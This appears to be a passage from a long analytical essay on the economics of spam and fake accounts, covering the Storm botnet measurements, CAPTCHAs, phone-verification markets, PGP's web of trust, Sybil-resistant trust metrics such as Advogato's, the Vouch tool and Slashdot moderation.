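Laurie and Clayton had to estimate spam's income from market prices and newspaper reports. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured it by taking over part of a live campaign.

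The campaign ran on Storm, a botnet with three layers. Worker machines sent the spam, a few master servers issued orders, and proxy machines relayed messages between them. The researchers infected eight virtual machines of their own, which joined the botnet as proxies. When orders passed through these proxies, the researchers replaced the link to the spammers' online pharmacy with a link to their own copy of the site. The copy recorded a sale when a visitor with something in the basket reached the purchase page, but it did not collect names or card numbers. The researchers argued that this was ethical because the botnet would have sent the spam anyway and their version removed the danger to anyone who clicked.

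Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, workers tried to send almost 350 million of these pharmacy messages. About 10,500 computers visited the shop, leaving out automated visitors such as security companies' crawlers. There were 28 sales, all but one for male-enhancement products, with a total value of $2,731.88. Revenue per message was therefore

$2,731.88 / 350,000,000 ≈ $0.0000078

or less than a thousandth of a cent. A charge of one-thousandth of a cent per message would have taken more than everything the campaign earned, while somebody who sent 60 emails a day would have paid about 22 cents a year.

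Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and chance alone could easily have made the count 20 or 40. Some of those visitors might also have given up before paying. The researchers warned against applying their sales rate to other campaigns. But even if the true revenue were five times higher, a charge of four-thousandths of a cent per message would have exceeded it.

The result changes half of Laurie and Clayton's argument. For their 43-second puzzle, they assumed that a spammer could earn 0.1 cents a message, more than a hundred times what Storm's pharmacy messages earned. At their price of $1 a day for a computer, less than one second of computing would have cost more than a Storm message earned, so even an easy puzzle would have made spam unprofitable for a spammer who had to buy computers.

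The calculation about hijacked machines still holds, because Storm could have solved the puzzles on its victims' computers. It could also use spam to infect more of them. Two other campaigns invited people to download a program that would have infected their computers. The researchers substituted a harmless program, which ran on 541 computers, and estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day to the whole botnet.

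Charging real money would not avoid this problem, since a hijacked computer could spend its owner's money on postage. In the slides they presented with their paper, Laurie and Clayton calculate that one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year. A thousandth of a cent would raise only $91 million, which would have to cover the cost of running an account for every person who sends email.

Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the full pharmacy campaign may have taken in around $7,000 a day over the whole period, or $9,500 a day while it was active. At the higher rate, a year-long campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million. The pharmacy business probably paid about half of that to whoever sent the spam. Hiring a botnet reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, sending 350 million messages would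 have cost more than $25,000, nine times what the intercepted part of the campaign earned. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending this spam for themselves, and that profit margins might be thin enough for a new defence to hurt them.

Filters had already cut much of the potential income. In test accounts, Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. Many smaller mail systems appeared to have no effective protection, and a disproportionate share of the buyers probably used them.

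### Following the card payments

A spammer who lost a botnet could rent another, and a new domain cost a few dollars. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something harder to replace. They followed the links in three months of spam, identified the sales organisation behind each shop and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks received the card payments.

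A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* (2011) reports that three banks handled most of the sales. One, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60% of the researchers' own purchases. Few banks would accept this business, and setting up an account with a new bank took far more time and money than registering a domain.

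Discover's *How to stop spammers* describes the proposal that followed, which was for Visa and Mastercard to refuse to settle payments to a known spammer's bank account. The idea raised civil liberties questions, but similar restrictions already blocked some online gambling payments.

Card networks began cutting merchants off, largely because drug and software companies complained about shops selling counterfeits of their products. Damon McCoy and colleagues tracked the merchants' banking relationships for two years and published the results as *Priceless* in 2012. Where a brand owner kept making test purchases and complaining, merchants lost their accounts, and some sales programmes closed or could no longer take cards, while others found new banks. Merchants also began screening their customers for investigators, and turned away some real buyers as a result.

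This is better evidence of deterrence than anything in the history of hashcash, because merchants changed how they did business and some stopped. It is harder to say how much this reduced spam overall, since other people were attacking the botnets in the same years. Refusing card payments works only against senders who need to accept them, so it doesn't stop a thief who wants passwords. It also depends on two card networks that can refuse payments to lawful businesses as well.

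### Tests that only a person was supposed to pass

Hashcash failed against botnets because computers could do the work. A CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", was meant to be a task that only a person could do. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began asking people who submitted web addresses to read an image of distorted letters, and automated submissions reportedly fell by more than 95%. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name in 2000. Yahoo used their tests to stop programs from opening free email accounts in bulk.

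CAPTCHA's inventors argued that the test would be useful whether it kept programs out or led someone to write a program that could pass it, since such a program would be an advance in AI. By 2003, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's version of the test 92% of the time.

Spammers could also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Marti Motoyama and colleagues reported in 2010 that solving services charged about $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs and some workers earned as little as 50 cents per thousand. They concluded that a CAPTCHA is better understood as a cost to spammers than as a barrier.

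How much a CAPTCHA deters spammers depends on where a site requires it. A tenth of a cent is more than 100 times what a Storm message earned, so a CAPTCHA on every message would have made the pharmacy campaign unprofitable. If the site requires one only at registration and the new account sends 1,000 messages, the CAPTCHA adds a ten-thousandth of a cent to the cost of each message, about an eighth of what a Storm message earned. Sites usually put the test at registration because people would not tolerate one for every message they wrote.

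Software has since become better than people at many of these tests. Andrew Searles and colleagues found in 2023 that people took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got it right between 50% and 84% of the time, while the best published programs took less than a second and were right 99.8% of the time. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues reported that their software solved 100% of the image challenges in Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2. AI models have improved considerably since then. People, especially those with poor eyesight, are now more likely than software to fail a visual test.

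### What a fake account costs

Many platforms also ask a new user for a phone number and text it a code. A market now sells those codes too. The sellers own thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers, receive the code and pass it to the customer. They can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study published in Science, calls this market a cornerstone of the wider trade in online manipulation.

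The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these prices on more than 500 platforms. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

| Country (average across platforms) | Price per code | Platform (average across countries) | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
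| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |

Verification codes for Japanese and Australian phone numbers are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. A code for a Japanese number costs about 49 times as much as one for a British number. Regulation can therefore raise the price of a fake account much more than platforms have, though it also makes phones harder to get for people without the right documents.

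A foreign buyer can often avoid the high price by using a phone number from a different country. Someone can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to post about an American election, and most readers will never know. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to phone numbers that reveal their country, so an operator who wants to seem local has to buy local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They reasonably attribute the rise to demand from influence operations, although prices don't show who was buying.

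A cheap code may not produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers, but numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from those of ordinary customers. Even so, Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

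An earlier experiment on Twitter gives some idea of how much a platform can raise the price of fake accounts. In the early 2010s, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers, or about 4 cents each, and used them to help Twitter recognise similar ones. Twitter then suspended millions of accounts. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% didn't work when delivered, so a working one effectively cost about 40 cents. Two weeks later, the sellers' list prices still hadn't changed, but the share that didn't work had dropped to 50%, so a working account cost about 8 cents.

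### X asks for a face or a fingerprint

With CAPTCHAs weak and phone codes cheap, X, formerly Twitter, has begun asking suspicious accounts for evidence that a person is present. Hutchinson reported the test on October 8 in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). If X's systems detect signs of automation, X asks the user to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks. X also plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera. According to X's announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), the test is for accounts flagged for "unusual or automated-looking activity".

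The test followed a year of large removals. In July X deleted 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). X also blocked real people from posting because their activity looked "automated", and in May PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from long-standing users this had happened to. The only advice in the error message was to try again later. Complaints on Reddit don't establish how often this happened, but a selfie or fingerprint at least gives these users a quick way to respond.

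Face ID lets an app confirm that a person registered on the phone has unlocked it. It doesn't show who wrote the posts or whether the person has only one account, which World ID, an identity scheme based on iris scans, tries to establish. An operator could hire people to pass the test, as spammers hired people to solve CAPTCHAs. If a worker earned $3 an hour and spent a minute on each check, the labour would cost 5 cents, half as much as the average phone code for an X account. The test could cost an operator much more if X compared faces across accounts or limited how many accounts could use the same phone, but X would then have to handle more sensitive information about its users.

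Hutchinson notes that, according to various reports, X's bot problem has worsened since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and promised to eliminate bots.

### Senders with nothing to sell

Measures against commercial spammers worked when the spammers couldn't shift the burden to someone else. The Storm botnet ran on its victims' computers, so a computational puzzle would have put little burden on its operators. But a counterfeit pharmacy advertised through spam needed its own bank account, and losing it cut off the income from every message at once. CAPTCHAs and phone codes fall between the two in effectiveness. They deter someone who needs thousands of accounts for a scheme that earns a few cents from each, but hardly affect someone who can make a dollar from each.

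Some people who post generated content are also after money. X shares revenue with some of its users, which rewards posts that attract replies whether or not anyone wants to read them. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X began using its own AI system, Grok, to remove accounts from the revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement. X is in a stronger position than the banks were, because it pays the money itself and can stop.

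A political influence operation runs on its sponsor's budget and doesn't need sales to cover the cost of its messages, so a higher price only reduces how many it can send. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X suspended accounts it linked to Iran, China and Russia before the US midterm elections in November. At the average price of 10 cents each, phone codes for 13,000 replacements would cost $1,300. The operators would also lose any followers and history the old accounts had, which may be worth much more than the codes, but a government can afford both.

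The appearance of public support is also cheap to buy. A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that about €10 would buy 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that tests platforms by buying fake engagement, finds that such services are still easy to obtain and relatively cheap. TikTok removed the fake activity on posts that the centre reported, but similar activity remained on unreported posts.

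Puzzles and fees work even less well on people who post generated text casually, to win an argument or to look knowledgeable on a forum. Laurie and Clayton looked for a gap between how much an honest person sends and how much a spammer sends, so that a puzzle could be made hard enough to stop only the spammer. Someone who posts three generated answers a day posts no more than an ordinary enthusiast, so there is no such gap. A ten-second puzzle for each answer would take that person half a minute a day, and they could pass any test for being human because they are human. A membership fee might put some of them off, but it would put off just as many people who write their own answers. If 10,000 members of a large forum each post three generated answers a day, its moderators have 30,000 to read every day.

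## Keys and people vouching for one another

In a web of trust, people vouch for one another's keys or accounts, with no central authority. Someone who can pass any test for being human may still find it hard to get a respected member to vouch for them. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and added a web of trust the following year. It was meant to solve the problem of telling whose key was whose, which had defeated Usenet's designers.

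### How a signature vouches for a key

Two PGP users meet, show each other identity documents and exchange slips of paper with their keys' fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a key, and is much easier to compare than the key itself. At home, each person downloads the other's key, checks that its fingerprint matches the paper, and uses their own secret key to sign a statement linking the downloaded key to the other person's name and email address. The procedure has changed little over the years. Before a key-signing session at a conference in Nice in 2025, Kleine-König, a Linux kernel developer, told people who had missed the deadline for sending in their keys to bring paper slips, "and of course your passport".

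Suppose Nadia wants to send a confidential file to Marek, whom she has never met. She has met Ruth, Owen and Lucía and signed their keys, and all three have signed a key with Marek's name on it. Nadia has told her software how much she trusts each of them to check other people's keys carefully. By default, GnuPG, the most widely used free version of PGP, accepts a key if it has one signature from someone she trusts fully or three from people she trusts "marginally".

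If Nadia trusts Ruth fully, Ruth's signature is enough. If she trusts all three marginally, she needs all three signatures. If she knows that Owen signs anything people give him, she can give him no trust, and his signature on Marek's key won't count, even though Owen's key is genuine. The chain can be up to five steps long but can only pass through people Nadia has rated.

Nadia still can't tell from any of this whether Marek is honest. The signatures show only that the key belongs to somebody whose passport has Marek's name in it, and a swindler with a valid passport can collect as many signatures as anyone else. Nadia's ratings record how careful her acquaintances are. PGP has no place to record whether a keyholder tells the truth or writes anything worth reading. Usenet administrators who followed NoCeM notices used PGP keys to judge an issuer by their record, without needing to know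 their name.

### Why most people never joined

In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar published "Why Johnny Can't Encrypt", a test of PGP 5.0 on 12 people who were used to email. Each played a political campaign volunteer and had 90 minutes to send a secret plan to the rest of the team. Only a third signed and encrypted a message correctly. Three sent the secret unencrypted by accident, and seven encrypted messages with their own public keys instead of the recipients'. Most of them struggled to understand what a key was for, so they were not equipped to judge how carefully an acquaintance checked passports before signing someone's key.

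The web that formed was small. Alexander Ulrich, Ralph Holz and colleagues found about 2.7 million keys in the public key directories as of the end of 2009. The largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other contained about 45,000, or one key in 60. The chance that two keys picked at random were both in this group was about one in 3,600. The web was more useful than that to the people in it, because people don't choose their correspondents at random and many of the keys were abandoned. But even within the group, a chain only helped a user who had rated the people along it.

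Signing has not caught on since. In February 2026, *AI slop is now everywhere* (Haverty, 2026), a message to a mailing list on internet history, suggested that authors should sign what they write, as an answer to generated text. Haverty, who worked on the ARPANET, found it curious that "no one seems to use these technologies". He had signed the message, but warned that the list's software would strip the signature before readers received it. Even an intact signature can't show who wrote the text, since a person can sign a generated essay as easily as one they wrote.

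### The keyserver flood of 2019

Users looked up one another's keys, and the signatures on them, on keyservers, which were public directories that copied their contents to one another. Anyone could upload a signature on a key without its owner's permission. The servers never deleted anything, partly because their designers feared that governments would force operators to remove or replace keys.

In June 2019, somebody attached about 55,000 junk signatures, totaling 17 mebibytes, to the key of Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a developer who had been working to make the key directories more resistant to abuse. Gillmor (2019) reports in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that an earlier attack on another developer had used only about 5,000. The attack worked even if nobody trusted the signatures, because their volume made the key hard to use. GnuPG could usually no longer import his key from the directories,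 and on computers that already had the full version, checking his signature on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

The more serious danger was to people who relied on the directories for security updates. If a thief steals a secret key, its owner publishes a notice revoking it, and other users' software must download the updated key to get the notice. If the key is too large to import, those users can't learn that it was revoked. The second victim, Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's FAQ, warned that importing a poisoned key would probably break a user's installation in hard-to-diagnose ways. The operators couldn't easily filter out the junk, because the servers could only stay synchronised if they all applied the same filters.

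A newly opened keyserver avoided the attack because it did not distribute signatures that other people had added to a key. It also published a name and email address only after the owner of the address had confirmed it. GnuPG's developers soon changed their program to ignore other people's signatures on keys downloaded from keyservers. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised readers to stop using keyservers and publish keys through their own internet domains, which makes the domain responsible for confirming whose key it is, much as DKIM does for email.

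These changes worked, but they weakened the web of trust. Although people could still send each other signatures directly, a stranger who looked up a key in the new directory could no longer see who had vouched for it.

### Where key signing stayed in use

During a discussion of flaws in GnuPG in December 2025, the security researcher Peter Gutmann asked whether anything used the "cobweb of trust". Another participant suggested that the developers of Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, did. He added that many cryptographers regarded Debian's key-signing parties as "LARPing", or dressing up and playing a part. Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, also named the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

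Debian has about a thousand official developers, who need their keys to upload new versions of programs. The archive's software checks the signature on each upload against the Debian keyring, a list of the developers' keys, and rejects the upload if the key isn't there. To get onto the list, an applicant normally needs existing developers to sign their key. Developers therefore have a clear reason to get keys signed, and the annual conference many of them attend gives them a regular chance to do it, whereas ordinary email users had neither.

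A small team maintains the Debian keyring and can remove a key, so the keyring is not a pure web of trust. Key signing establishes which key belongs to the person the other developers have got to know, but Debian doesn't treat a signed key as proof of good character. Applicants must show separately that they have the necessary skills and accept the project's principles, usually after contributing for some time.

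Kernel developers have a similar arrangement, in which two of them must sign a newcomer's key. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, a branch of the Linux Foundation, describes this rule and says that one administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, looks after the whole collection of keys. Many older signatures used a hash function called SHA-1, which GnuPG no longer treats as secure, so people have to sign again for their signatures to count. A developer who lives far from the usual conferences may have to pay for a flight to find two people who can check a passport, and someone who contributes under a pseudonym can't show a passport in that name.

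### Douceur's result

Debian and the kernel project each have somebody who decides which keys to accept. John Douceur's 2002 proof about Sybil attacks applies to networks where nobody has that power. In his model, participants know each other only through messages and want to be sure that two identities belong to two different parties. They can test the identities themselves or rely on vouching from identities they have already accepted.

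A test for fake accounts has to demand something scarce, such as computing work. If an attacker has 100 times the computing power of the weakest participant the system wants to admit, the attacker can pass as up to 100 participants. That limit holds only if everyone takes the test at once, because otherwise one computer can take it repeatedly under new names.

A system is even more vulnerable to fakes when it relies on accepted identities to vouch for new ones. Suppose it admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for. Once an attacker has q fakes inside, they can vouch for as many more as the attacker likes. A system without a central authority could therefore keep fakes out only if its participants had nearly equal resources and coordinated their tests. A large public network can't meet those conditions, especially when some participants control botnets.

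### Limiting how much trust can flow

Raph Levien, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, accepted that some fakes would get in and tried to limit their number. He studied trust metrics, which use a record of who vouches for whom to calculate which accounts to accept. The simplest one accepts everyone connected to a trusted starting point by a chain of vouches, so one fooled member can let in any number of fakes. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had shown that even the best trust metric doesn't perform very well when it judges one key at a time.

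A stricter rule might require vouches from n different members. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, points out that an attacker can then pick a genuine member who got in with exactly n vouches, take over the n accounts that gave them, and use those accounts to vouch for a fake instead. The fake now has the same support the genuine member had, so the rule must accept it. The attacker can repeat this for as many fakes as needed.

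Levien's alternative judges all the accounts together and treats acceptance as a limited supply that flows through the network. The supply starts at a few accounts chosen in advance, called seeds. Each account has a capacity, the most units it can receive, which shrinks with distance from the seeds. An accepted account uses up one unit and can pass the rest to the accounts it has vouched for. A standard algorithm then routes the units so that as many accounts as possible are accepted.

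In a small example, one founder has a capacity of 10. Accounts one step away have a capacity of 3, those two steps away have 2, and all others have 1. The founder vouches for Jonas, Kim and Lena. Jonas and Lena each vouch for two real newcomers. Kim is fooled into vouching for one fake, whose owner has created 1,000 fakes that all vouch for one another.

| Account | Capacity | Receives | Uses | Passes on |
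|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Jonas | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lena | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kim | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Each of the four newcomers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First fake | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second fake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other 998 fakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The site accepts ten accounts, two of them fake. A million fakes would do no better than 1,000, because everything they receive has to pass through Kim, who has only two units to give. If the attacker also fooled Lena, up to four fakes could get in, at the expense of her newcomers. In general, if cₓ is the capacity of a fooled member x,

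fakes accepted ≤ sum of (cₓ − 1) over all fooled members

The method depends on the seeds. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) explains that without them an attacker could copy the entire network, with one fake for every real member and the same pattern of vouches, and no calculation could distinguish the copy from the original. Levien complains that people had used attacks on weak trust metrics to argue, "incorrectly", that networks need a central identity service. His method avoids checking everyone's identity centrally, but somebody still has to choose the seeds. It limits the number of fakes without ruling them out, so it doesn't contradict Douceur's result.

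### Advogato

Levien tried the method on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that he opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the software ran the calculation once for each level. People without certification couldn't post articles to the front page. According to C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric*, the four seeds were Levien and three other developers.

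The site's capacities were much larger than those in the example. Ruderman gives them as 800 for a seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away, and 50 for accounts three steps away. A fooled member next to a seed could let in up to 199 fakes, while a fooled member three steps away could let in up to 49. He saw little reason to think people close to the seeds were that much harder to fool.

He also found that an attacker can raise the limit. Suppose an attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members far from the seeds with a capacity of 1 each. Under the formula, the distant members add nothing, so at most 399 fakes can get in. But the attacker can have the high-capacity member vouch for a fake, which then vouches for the 400 distant members. This brings them closer to the seeds and, in Ruderman's example, raises their capacity to 25. The formula then allows 400 × 24 + 399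 = 9,999 fakes. *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* describes this attack, and a reader who defended Levien's proof in the comments later conceded the point. Ruderman thought PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by their links, was more robust, because it limits an attacker's gain according to how prominent the fooled pages were before the attack.

Nobody seems to have needed anything so elaborate. The best-known fake on Advogato was an account called "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified it as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site. One of them knew the account probably wasn't Stallman's but certified it anyway because he "deserves props". Levien's formula limits the damage when a few members are fooled, but it offers no protection against an account that so many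 members certified, and the real Stallman would have received much the same certifications.

Members also certified people for other reasons. Ruderman describes the pressure to rate friends as Masters when they were Apprentices. Certifications also affected which online diaries a reader saw, so people certified good diarists. Some concluded that the software had failed when it accepted members whom others considered cranks, although it was never meant to measure whether a person's opinions were sensible.

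Levien reported that after about 18 months Advogato had more than 1,000 active accounts and extremely little trolling and spam, which he called "strong anecdotal evidence" for its trust metric. According to *FOAF and OpenID*, a research group at MIT thought in 2007 that the metric worked well enough to consider letting Advogato's Journeyers comment on its blog. But a small site for programmers offered spammers few customers, and nobody ran a similar site without the trust metric for comparison. Advogato nearly closed in 2006, but another developer, Steve Rainwater, took it over and ran it until 2016.

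### Vouching for code contributors in 2026

Open-source projects invite strangers to submit code changes, and a maintainer has to review each one. Mitchell Hashimoto, who wrote the terminal program Ghostty, argues that for more than 20 years the effort of understanding a program kept out most poor submissions. AI tools now let people produce plausible-looking changes without understanding them. In February 2026, Hashimoto released *Vouch*, software that lets a project accept submissions only from people on a list.

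The list is a plain text file with one username per line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and the maintainer can add a reason, such as "Submitted AI slop". When someone submits a change on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, Vouch looks up the username and can automatically close the submission if the person isn't on the list. A project can also admit strangers and block only the people it has denounced.

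Newcomers to Hashimoto's own projects don't need a sponsor who already knows them. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes his advice that they introduce themselves and describe how they'd like to contribute. Only people who can change the project's code can vouch for someone, and those they vouch for can't vouch for others. This makes the system within a single project more like a guest list than a web of trust, and it prevents fake accounts from vouching for more fakes.

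A language model can write a friendly introduction as easily as it can write code, but Vouch reduces how much of the maintainer's time a stranger can take up. If a maintainer needs 20 minutes to discover that a plausible change is worthless and one minute to read an introduction, 30 bad submissions take ten hours and 30 introductions take half an hour. Denouncing someone is less effective, because that person can open another free GitHub account and introduce themselves again.

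Among honest people, Vouch is most likely to put off those who want to contribute only once, such as a user who finds a bug, repairs one line and never returns. Hashimoto says Vouch mainly prevents low-effort "drive-by" contributions of this kind. Some of those repairs are useful, though, and a user may not bother to write an introduction and wait for a reply first. Projects set their own rules, so a stricter one could require a sponsor who knows the applicant's work. Such a sponsor is hard to find when the applicant's first piece of work is still waiting for approval. Invitation-only websites have the same difficulty.

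Vouch can also read other projects' lists, so a person whom one project trusts is automatically allowed to contribute to another. Hashimoto hopes this will grow into a web of trust across many projects. But such a web would bring back the weakness Levien described. If a careless project vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, every project that adopts its list accepts all 1,000, because nothing limits how much trust one project can pass on. A mistaken denunciation would spread the same way, and the person denounced would have to persuade either the first project to correct its list or several projects to reverse the decision.

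Within days a programmer had built an index of the public lists. According to rosslazer's *Show HN*, the index scores each person and gives more weight to vouches from projects with more stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. This makes a careless but obscure project less dangerous. But anyone can open accounts and use them to give stars, so an attacker could make an obscure project look important.

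Vouch had 3,024 stars by February 16, eleven days after Hashimoto created the project page, according to ecosyste.ms. That count reflects developers' interest, but not how many projects turned Vouch on, how many bad submissions it stopped or how many newcomers gave up.

Tangled, a smaller code-sharing site, introduced its own version around the beginning of May. One of its developers wrote in *2026-18* (2026), a weekly work diary, that it was already helping him identify trustworthy submissions through people in his network. The next week's entry, *2026-19* (2026), reported that when a maintainer vouches for or denounces somebody over a submission, Tangled now includes a link to the submission so that people in the maintainer's circle can look at it and decide for themselves. This addresses the trouble with "rms" on Advogato, where people gave certifications for different reasons without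 recording them.

### The plan to replace the kernel's key signing

The Linux Foundation has been working on a replacement for the kernel's PGP keys since late 2024. LF Decentralized Trust sees two main problems with the present system. It is useful only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, but developers may have good reasons to keep some relationships private. It also takes a lot of manual work, which would be hard to justify for the foundation's hundreds of other projects.

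In the proposed system, two developers who know each other privately exchange signed statements on their phones or computers. Each statement refers to a lasting identifier, so a developer can replace an old key without collecting new signatures. The project can then issue each developer a membership credential. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show other projects that they hold such a credential without identifying themselves. If the project issues only one credential per person, it can also serve as a personhood credential.

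The designers tested the exchange of statements at a conference in February 2026, where 200 people made more than 650 connections in a day, or about six or seven each. This is much faster than comparing fingerprints on paper. But people at a conference readily connect with people they have just met, so a connection may show little more than that two people were in the same room. The kernel's rule of two signatures provides some assurance because developers expect each other to check passports before signing.

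In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, the description of a talk to kernel developers in Prague on October 7, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) called the technology ready for the kernel project to adopt. All three work for organisations developing it. It was still a proposal at that point, and the kernel's maintainers were due to review it the next day.

Its supporters often cite the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. A developer using a false name helped the project for two years, became one of its maintainers and then added a hidden way to break into other people's computers. A proof of personhood would probably not have stopped this, because the account was presumably run by one or more real people. Requiring two established developers to meet each newcomer would have made the attack harder, since someone would have had to appear in person with a passport. But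 a government could supply both the person and the passport, and LF Decentralized Trust thinks a government was probably responsible. The attacker gained control of XZ mainly by doing useful work, which neither check would have flagged as suspicious.

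## Reputation scores and the detection of sockpuppets

The attacker who took over XZ Utils earned trust by doing useful work. Many websites grant trust similarly, by tracking what each account has done and letting accounts with good records reach more people. Slashdot, a technology news site founded in 1997, built one of the earliest large systems of this kind to handle thousands of comments a day.

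### How Slashdot chose its moderators

At first Slashdot's staff deleted bad comments themselves. When they could no longer keep up, the site's founder, Rob Malda, picked about 25 moderators, then 400 more whose comments the first group had rated highly. Several dozen of the 400 soon lost their powers for abusing them. *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999), which Malda wrote under his screen name, explains the system that followed, in which almost any regular reader could moderate for a short time.

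Each comment on Slashdot had a score from −1 to 5. Anonymous comments started at 0 and those from registered users at 1. Each account also had karma, which depended largely on how moderators had rated its past comments. Comments from users with very good karma started at 2. Every half hour the software counted the new comments and gave out tokens in proportion. A user who collected enough tokens became a moderator. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* compares this to jury duty, because nobody knew when their turn would come. Only users with non-negative karma who read the site about as often as the average member were eligible. Slashdot also excluded the newest few thousand accounts, so nobody could open an account and start moderating immediately.

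A Slashdot moderator received five points, and each point raised or lowered one comment's score by one. Unused points expired after three days, because Malda didn't want people to save them for a topic they felt strongly about. Nobody could both moderate and post in the same discussion. Readers chose the minimum score a comment needed for them to see it. Someone in a hurry could set this threshold at 4 to see only the best-rated comments. A threshold of −1 showed everything, so Slashdot could hide spam without deleting it.

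In metamoderation, other users reviewed a random selection of moderators' past ratings and judged whether each was fair. Only the oldest 92.5% of accounts could take part. Moderators whose ratings often seemed unfair could lose their eligibility to moderate.

### What the moderators missed

*Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) examined two months of Slashdot's records from 2003, with 489,948 comments and 293,608 ratings by 24,069 moderators. Metamoderators agreed with 92% of the ratings they reviewed. They agreed with 94% of those that raised a comment's score but only 77% of those that lowered one. Ordinary readers made nearly all the ratings, while paid editors, who had unlimited points, made just 2.4%.

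The 92% figure is better evidence of shared taste than of accuracy, because metamoderators saw the original verdict before giving their own and nobody had scored the comments independently for comparison.

Slow moderation was a bigger problem. Half of a typical discussion's comments appeared within 174 minutes, and more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to do so. Moderators also rated 59% of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7% of those in the last fifth. Later comments may have been worse on average, but that can't explain why moderators corrected fewer of the mistakes made on low-scoring comments. When someone unfairly marked down a comment, another moderator corrected the rating 57% of the time if the comment's score was 4 and 25% of the time if it was −1. An anonymous newcomer who posted something valuable late in a discussion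 had little chance of being noticed.

Slashdot made it harder for one person with several accounts to promote a comment. A comment needed two to five positive ratings to reach a score of 4, depending on its starting score, so the person needed several of those accounts to be moderators at about the same time.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

Slashdot's restrictions on new accounts mostly affected people who had done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that some such unfairness is unavoidable when new names are free, because anyone with a bad reputation can switch to a new name. They recount how someone calling herself Kim, who said she was 15, deceived an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Members then agreed to give a coordinator information proving that they were parents, and the suspicion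 put off some newcomers.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, people meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what someone has done under a given name, but a person who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

The table follows one person through four meetings. It assumes everyone else cooperates, except to punish a cheat or to collect "dues" from a newcomer. A newcomer pays dues by cooperating with an established member who cheats them.

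| What the person does | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays honest under an established name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cheats once, keeps the name and accepts punishment | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
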